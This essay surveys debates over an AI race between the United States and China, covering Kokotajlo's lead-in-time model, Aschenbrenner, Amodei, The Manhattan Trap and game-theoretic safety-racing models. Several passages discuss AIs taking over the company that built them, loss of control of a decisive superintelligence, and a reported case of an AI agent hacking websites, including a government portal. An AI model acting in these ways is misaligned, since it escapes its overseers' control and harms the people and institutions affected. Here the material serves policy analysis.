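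But Soviet engineers had to build an entire plutonium industry, whereas a thief who copies a finished AI model can run it as soon as he has enough chips. Security at AI labs may also be poor. Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the labs. One theft could end a lead immediately, even if engineers usually learn slowly from their competitors.

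Kokotajlo defended the claim again in 2025, in the comments on Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* If China were making technological progress at 100 times the normal speed, he wrote, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to buy a Chinese product, take it apart and work out how to make it. By then it would probably be obsolete. He also expected spying to decline, because AIs would replace the people who know the secrets and human spies could not get jobs at companies staffed by AIs.

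Davidson asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, and Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He had been imagining that only the leader had superintelligence. If other countries had AI of similar quality, he agreed, diffusion might speed up almost as much as research. A follower whose AI was six months behind would copy faster than people can but more slowly than the leader invents. So the claim that diffusion happens at human speed is most plausible when followers must rely on human engineers. In a slow takeoff, followers would have fairly good AI for most of that time, so the claim is weakest in the kind of takeoff the 2019 post discussed.

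A secretive project also needs funding. In 2019 Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. Christiano replied that such labs could stay out of the market only because they didn't yet make anything of much value. Once AI was valuable, a project that sold its products could buy far more computing power and energy than one that didn't. In a booming economy, investors who could afford a secret project one year might be far too poor to fund it the next. Kokotajlo came to think this was a real problem.

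There are at least two ways around the pressure to sell. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole fast-growing economy and spend the money on one secret project, whose budget would then grow as quickly as everyone else's. Only a state can do this, so the pressure is a bigger obstacle for a company than for a country.

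The weaker projects might also join forces and refuse to share their work with the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he thinks AI progress comes largely from a few exceptional people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano thinks computing power, energy and data matter more than exceptional people, and that a coalition would look much like the ordinary world economy. Kokotajlo replies that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could always gang up on the strongest but usually don't, and that he expects two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. If so, they would probably keep each other in check, as the great powers did, and nobody would dominate.

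### Britain's attempt to keep its machines secret

If hoarding technology works so well, someone should have tried it during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo correctly recalls that England did, and that spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officers. Parliament banned the export of cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and kept restrictions on exporting machines until 1843. It also barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824.

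Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorized the designs of the spinning machines. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered machines running in Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had patented the original machine in 1769, so Britain's lead over the United States in this technology lasted about 21 years, less than the 30 years that Kokotajlo's argument requires.

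Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could keep its secrets better than Britain did, because a single organisation leaks less than an entire economy. The project would also need to keep them for only a few months or years, while spies had decades to steal from Britain. He seems right that scale made Britain's task harder, since it had to watch a great many mills and workers. But Slater's case shows that one well-informed person can be enough to carry the secrets out, and an engineer at an AI company doesn't have to break the law to take a job with a competitor.

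### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo noticed a serious error that he thought none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

He compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between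 them shrinks sharply.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead. Its rival gains 99 ideas a year, so it needs about three years to reach the leader's current total. Then research everywhere becomes 10 times faster, and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year while its rival gains 990. A year later the leader's advantage has grown slightly, to 310 ideas, but its rival now needs less than four months to reach the leader's current total. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need an advantage of almost 3,000 ideas.

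This greatly weakens the original argument. Kokotajlo had said that faster progress reduces the lead a project needs from 30 years to three. But when most progress is public, faster progress also reduces the lead a project has by about the same proportion. A project that was three years ahead and needed to be 30 years ahead is now about four months ahead and needs to be three years ahead, so it still has only about a tenth of the lead it needs. In Kokotajlo's words, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be "almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead" in the twentieth century.

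Being ahead can also help a project extend its lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, large companies can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and a popular product brings in more data. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma has modelled how an early lead can reinforce itself in this way across a whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks such effects would have to be very strong to make up for the shrinking lead.

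The model is still crude. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", adding that his model was "a bit janky". Counting ideas also treats them all as equally useful, but a project only a few ideas ahead could win if one of them made a new weapon possible.

Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead was enough after the Industrial Revolution, and that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. He also stands by the claim in his title, which is only that a gradual takeoff *can* lead to a decisive strategic advantage. But he says his original argument was wrong, and that the corrected version leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion": the more widely takeoff spreads across projects, the less likely any one project is to dominate. He doesn't replace the 30% with a new figure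 in the review. He felt "confused" because his model now suggested domination was unlikely, while his reading of history suggested rapid takeovers had happened many times.

### A country, a company, or an AI inside one

Christiano agreed with part of the conclusion. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. A company with enough computing power to take over the world would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it would look more like a coalition of states.

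Another commenter noted that Kokotajlo had taken his 30-year figure from the largest countries and applied it to AI projects, which are much smaller. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000th of the world economy, so it would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. Most of its path to domination would be growing to the size of a great power, and the 30-year comparison doesn't show how it would do that.

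Kokotajlo answered with Cortés again. He imagines a company taking over the American government by lobbying and activism with the help of its technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against it. He also usually imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company. This is possible, but it depends on how persuasive AI becomes and how well governments defend themselves, much more than on a 30-year lead in weapons. The comparison with old fleets and empires doesn't help us judge either of those things.

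A lead is most likely to survive when the leader makes a large part of the progress itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't derive this number from the model. If the leader's own AI did most of its research, it would depend less on public ideas, and its lead in time could last while its lead in capability grew.

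By 2025 he was making much stronger claims. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argued that a six-month lead could let China, or perhaps even Israel, outgrow every other country, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. He equated those six months with 50 years of military progress, which is correct if progress is 100 times faster. But he was assuming the year-long takeoff of *AI 2027*, which is much closer to a sudden jump than the takeoff he had set out to discuss in 2019.

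## The view that the leader must stay ahead

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks whoever has superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over whoever doesn't, and that the United States and its allies must therefore reach it before China. Unlike Kokotajlo, who reasoned from old fleets and empires, Aschenbrenner starts with the work AI could do and then works out its military effects.

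### From automated research to robot factories

Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 this could amount to 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects them to make progress only about ten times faster, because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Better algorithms were already cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Ten years of such progress in one year would cut it by a factor of about 100,000.

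Research can keep accelerating only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. As a rough check, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold over four years, while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If AI researchers became 100 times cheaper to run, a lab could run 100 times as many, but would need only ten times as many to repeat the improvement.

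But this credits the researchers with all the progress. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train AI grew about as fast as the algorithms improved, so the researchers probably also had far more chips to experiment on. Automating research adds researchers but not chips. Aschenbrenner also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of machine learning researchers at universities don't contribute more to progress at the leading labs.

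Aschenbrenner expects the AI scientists to then work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the advantage such a lead would give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

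He says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. By Kokotajlo's conversion, a three-year lead would be enough if progress were ten times faster than normal, but a two-month lead would require progress 120 times faster than normal. The Gulf War is also a generous example. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003.

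Aschenbrenner thinks robots mainly lack good software, which AI researchers could write. At first, people would do the physical work in factories under AI direction, and later robots would run the factories and build more robots. He thinks the economy could grow by 30% a year or more, and that the leader could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, enough to win on quantity alone.

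The leader's gain from faster growth depends on how soon the rival's growth speeds up too. Suppose two economies start out the same size. If one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. If the second switches to 30% growth after one year, the first stays about 26% larger. Aschenbrenner thinks an economy could double several times a year. With two doublings a year, a one-year head start would make the leader nearly four times as large.

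Finally, he claims older armed forces would have no chance against such a country, even if they had nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and there would be thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since nobody has built any of these systems at close to that scale.

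Only some of these steps need an intelligence explosion.

| Step | Does it need an intelligence explosion? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of AI research in one | Yes, this is the explosion | Enough chips for experiments |
| Decades of military progress in a few years | Only if the lead is a matter of months | AI that does military research many times faster than people |
| Robot factories and mass production | No, faster growth is enough | A rival that joins the boom years later |
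| A margin older arsenals can't meet | Not against conventional forces, perhaps against nuclear ones | A lead worth 20 to 30 years, or far greater output |

Aschenbrenner says his conclusion holds whether the intelligence explosion takes less than a year or a few years. That seems right for most of the table, but in a slower takeoff the leader has to be years ahead.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

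Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since 2024 that a group of democracies should hold the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes his original plan for an "entente" whose members would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could become democratic and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military.

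Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), argued that access to chips could decide the outcome. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get them, it and the United States would both have such AI. He doubted this balance would be stable, because China could put more of its talent and its large industrial base into military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then use it to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars would be hard to hide.

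By 2026 the plan had become more detailed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other, agree on safety rules and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined. He says a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Those two armies are roughly 500 years apart, so a three-year lead would be that large only if progress were more than 150 times faster than normal.

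Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about what keeps the leader ahead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls chips and the tools for making them the "single greatest bottleneck". Aschenbrenner also supports export controls, but in 2024 he thought China could probably make good enough chips itself. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He worried most about theft, because a spy could explain the key algorithms in an hour's phone call, or copy a finished model and let it start improving itself in China. If he is right, chip controls won't preserve the lead unless the labs also become much more secure against theft.

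### Races that end and races that don't

Another argument for competing doesn't depend on gaining a decisive lead. In ChinaTalk's *AI Race: Why The US Has to Compete*, Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and only the order at the end matters. An indefinite race has no finish line, any loss can be reversed, and what matters is not being behind at any point. Their example is the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker puts on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend.

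The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War has been classed as an indefinite race, one with no end point. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made older ships obsolete, but Germany could build the new type too. Neither side could stop building, because a weaker fleet might invite an attack.

Prasad and Welch think AI is a race with no finish line, and conclude that the United States must never fall behind. They worry that if China caught up or moved ahead for a while, and its leaders didn't expect this to last, they might attack Taiwan while they could. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia". Arbel and Tokson also say there is no finish line, but they conclude that the race isn't real.

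Prasad and Welch's examples also count against part of their advice. They want the United States to increase its lead, but in one of Mulder's cases, Japan's leaders decided to attack America in 1941 because they expected to become ever more dependent on it. China might feel the same pressure if it were falling further behind and losing access to chips. Prasad and Welch also warn that the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially if China developed transformative AI first. Such a gap would be very hard to reverse, so the race would be much closer to a definite one than they say.

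### Why slowing down looks dangerous

When a government delays an ordinary product by a year, people lose about a year of its benefits. On Aschenbrenner's view, a year's delay in AI could give another country a permanent lead. Neither he nor Amodei opposes every delay. Both would use part of a lead for safety work, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower progress. But they want the United States to be well ahead first, or to slow down without giving up its lead.

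Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a treaty under which everyone slowed down "fanciful". The arms treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI could decide everything, a country that secretly broke the treaty could win outright. New data centres would be hard to hide, since he expects the largest to need 100 gigawatts of electricity, but a country that already had them would only have to restart its research.

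He wants the United States to get clearly ahead, by perhaps two years, and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to trust that promise when it no longer had the power to enforce it.

### Fear of a rival's values and fear of its carelessness

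Some people who want to beat China fear what its government would do with an AI it controlled. Others fear that China would lose control of its AI.

Aschenbrenner mostly fears the Chinese government's power. He says robot police and soldiers would never refuse an order, and near-perfect lie detectors would find every opponent, so a dictator could rule permanently. Scott Alexander thought almost any ruler would be tolerable once AI had made everyone rich. Aschenbrenner doesn't trust any ruler that far. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes.

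Amodei also ranks the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and the list includes AI companies too. He adds that if several countries had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still repress its own people. An American lead might therefore protect Taiwan without helping people in China, unless America also used that lead to change how China is governed.

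President Trump gave the other reason when he told CBS News in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails," as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. That isn't accurate. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbot providers to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, although the rules are more about what chatbots say than about keeping control of very capable systems. American companies have also had failures. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other labs then reported similar incidents.

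*Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with doubt that America is more likely than China to shut down a profitable but dangerous project. Others reply that America has a freer press, more protection for whistleblowers and more checks on its leaders. One commenter attributes about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher risk that AI takes over, and three-fifths to a worse future if it doesn't. Another says the same people give different reasons at different times.

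The reason for wanting America to stay ahead changes what its government should do. Suppose American researchers find a reliable way to make AI obey its developers. America should share the method if the danger is China's carelessness, but sharing it could make things worse if the danger is what the Chinese government would do with an obedient AI. Fear of carelessness is also a reason to worry about a rushed American project. Chip controls make sense for either reason, but they reduce the risk of an accident only if the leading country is more careful.

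Another commenter points out that the choice is usually between China getting the same AI 6 to 12 months after America and getting it 3 to 6 months after, and rarely between AI in America and AI in China. Unless those few months determine who rules, both countries end up with powerful AI, and American policymakers would have to deal with China's values and carelessness anyway.

### What the two governments say they want

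According to Transformer, the first line of the American AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for "global dominance in AI". In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In the November CBS interview he said he didn't mind guardrails but opposed any regulation that would put America in "a deep second position".

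On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that America would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". But The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the technology had "some bad elements" to manage. The next day he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He gave no details. He also said China was second and "there really is no third place".

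American officials define winning differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it meant the world running on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) a distraction. If winning means market share, selling chips to China can count as progress. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Trump as open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips. Amodei thinks such sales would give up the American lead.

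China's published plans emphasise using AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The more recent AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and help with an ageing population, and Transformer reports that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Alexander did.

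In public, Chinese leaders call for cooperation. Xi said in July 2026 that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

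A government wouldn't publish a secret plan to build superintelligence first, so these documents can't rule one out. Transformer adds that China hasn't pooled its computing power under state control, which Transformer says a serious national project would require. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require China to be racing yet, because he expects it to start once its leaders see what AI can do. China's current plans are therefore weak evidence for or against his prediction.

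### Whether the companies can be believed

Many of the people who warn about China make money from the warning, and Transformer lists many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

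Karpf (2026) similarly points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei asked the industry to slow down when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, winning the commercial race. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves.

Someone with a financial stake in a policy can still be right about it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants looser ones. Each says its preferred policy would help America win, and each would benefit from that policy, so their motives are no guide to which policy is better. Transformer's main funder has also paid for work at RAND and another research group that Transformer names among the influences on the Biden administration's China policy, but that doesn't make the article wrong. These financial interests are a good reason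 to check factual claims such as Altman's, and to be suspicious when a company uses the same threat to justify everything it wants.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, mostly leaves motives aside. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination when factories, energy, minerals and allies matter too. Aschenbrenner's answer is the robot factories, but he thinks China may well build power stations and data centres faster than America can. If production decides the contest, America could therefore reach superintelligence first and still be overtaken.

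## The view that racing for a decisive lead defeats its own purpose

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that such a program would make the United States less safe. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The other is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, the paper argues, a race could end in war, in an AI that nobody controls, or in the loss of democracy in the winning country.

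### Why a secure lead could start a war

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could strike back. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's missiles would end this protection. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to build one, they could accept permanent subordination or try to stop the project by force. They might launch cyberattacks, bomb data centres and chip factories, or even use a small nuclear weapon, and hope the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

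They see three ways to avoid this danger, and think none of them helps the case for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but foreign intelligence agencies can watch the huge data centres, electricity use and many well-known researchers the project would need. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that neither country would have time to spare for safety.

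This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to get far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on alignment. A lead that large gives a rival the strongest reason to attack, but if the rival is close behind, the United States has no time to be careful.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

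A war could also start without a planned attack on data centres. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win. A weaker country that was falling behind might let an AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman treat governments as either aware of what superintelligence means or unaware of it. The doubts about preventive war point to a case they leave out, in which a government believes in superintelligence enough to spend billions on it but not enough to start a war over it. Two such governments could race for years without fighting.

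### Why a decisive weapon would be harder to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence would do more damage if the superintelligence is decisive, because an AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control.

Proponents of this view also think developers would be more likely to lose control of a decisive system. Such a system would have to be far ahead of every army and every other advanced AI of its time, which probably requires very fast progress. Researchers would have little time to develop new control methods, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on one many times more capable. A race would increase the risk by moving money and staff from safety to capability.

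The claim about likelihood depends on a fast takeoff, though the claim about damage is hard to dispute. Kokotajlo argued that one project could also pull ahead gradually, which would give its developers more time. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because they expect losing countries to notice early and intervene, and gradual advances to spread across borders. But intervening would again mean confronting a nuclear power, and people who expect a lasting lead dispute that advances would spread quickly enough to prevent one.

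### Why winning could end democracy

An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat every institution at home. The few people who controlled it, at a company or in the security services, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. Winning the race could therefore threaten American democracy, which Americans usually give as the reason their country should win instead of China. Katzke and Futerman agree with them that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China or Russia.

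*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper published in AI Frontiers, raises the questions of how Congress could oversee an agency with this much power and how courts could enforce rulings against it. Even if the first people in charge meant well, a single corrupt official or a successful hack could turn the country into a dictatorship.

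Developers could build an AI to refuse illegal orders from its operators, as soldiers should. But someone would have to decide which orders it should refuse, which is a political and legal question as well as a technical one. A crash program would work quickly and in secret, with little time to consider the question and no public debate. Katzke and Futerman also suspect that no safeguard could restrain so much power, in which case the best possible result might be a well-meaning despot.

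The permanent dictator whom Aschenbrenner fears could therefore also be an American, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

This argument implies that winning is less valuable. Suppose a Chinese victory would certainly lead to a permanent dictatorship, and an American victory would have a 40% chance of doing so. An American victory would then have only a 60% chance of preventing a dictatorship, so there would be less benefit to weigh against the risks of war and losing control. The argument doesn't show that America would be better off losing, since a Chinese victory would give the same power to a government that already has fewer checks on it.

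The danger also depends on whether the country or a single project holds the lead. If several American companies had systems of similar strength, none of them could easily overpower the others, even if the United States were far ahead of China. A Manhattan Project for AI would remove that protection by putting the best researchers, chips and systems under one management.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust

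Someone who accepts all these dangers may still think a race is unavoidable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, sums up the usual argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

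In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. The trust dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, whose own table makes sense only if the rival's number comes first. The prisoner's dilemma table is an illustration that changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
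|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival races, a country in either game gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better. If the rival holds back, the country gets 10 by also holding back, while racing gets it 2 in the trust dilemma and 12 in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma therefore always leads to a race, while in the trust dilemma mutual restraint is also stable once both sides expect it.

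Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low payoff because a country with no competitor could still provoke a war, lose control of its AI or suffer a coup. They also assume that governments want security rather than domination. A government that wants "global dominance in AI", the goal in the American AI Action Plan, might well give racing alone a payoff of 12.

We can also use their numbers to work out how much trust a country needs to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that countries don't need perfect proof of each other's restraint. They need less certainty when a race would be worse for everyone.

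But in their table, a country that holds back alone scores only one point less than it would in a race. That penalty seems too small, since they also say that a government focused on survival would treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If the payoff for holding back alone were −50 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back for doing the same to be the better choice.

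One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples has the same problem. In it, the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say this government would build the superintelligence despite the threat to humanity. On these figures, it would hold back only if it could reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10%.

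### How competing teams give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much safety competitors give up to get ahead. The competitors are n teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

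A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

For example, two teams might race with µ and e both equal to 1, with neither knowing its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while the other stays completely safe, its chance of winning rises to about 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54, so both teams have an incentive to reduce safety.

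The teams stop when both have lowered their safety to 0.5. If one team went down to 0.4, its chance of winning would again rise to 59.5%, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had if both had been careful.

More generally, if a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, so the expected gain is seε/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is more than 1.

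The model has different formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and settings | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
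| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does making skill more important. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

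Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster is more likely when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close.

In that last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to 1. If e is 1, a leader has an 80% chance of causing a disaster when it is 0.2 ahead and a 20% chance when it is 0.8 ahead. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead would let the United States be careful. But the model leaves out the possibility that a large lead provokes an attack.

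The model resembles a prisoner's dilemma because both teams would be better off if both were careful, yet each gains by being a little less careful than the other. In it, no team can choose not to build AI, so somebody always wins. A government could solve the dilemma for companies by making them all follow the same safety rules, but Rendall and colleagues note that such rules are much harder to impose on countries.

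These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without any precautions always causes a disaster. The rows with e = 1 also assume that a rival's success is no better than a disaster. If people consider human extinction much worse than losing to a rival, e is lower and they cut fewer corners.

### How bad losing control has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is a separate variable, C.

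Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The model's formulas then imply that each state races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a game of trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A race can therefore be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust, depending on how much worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be.

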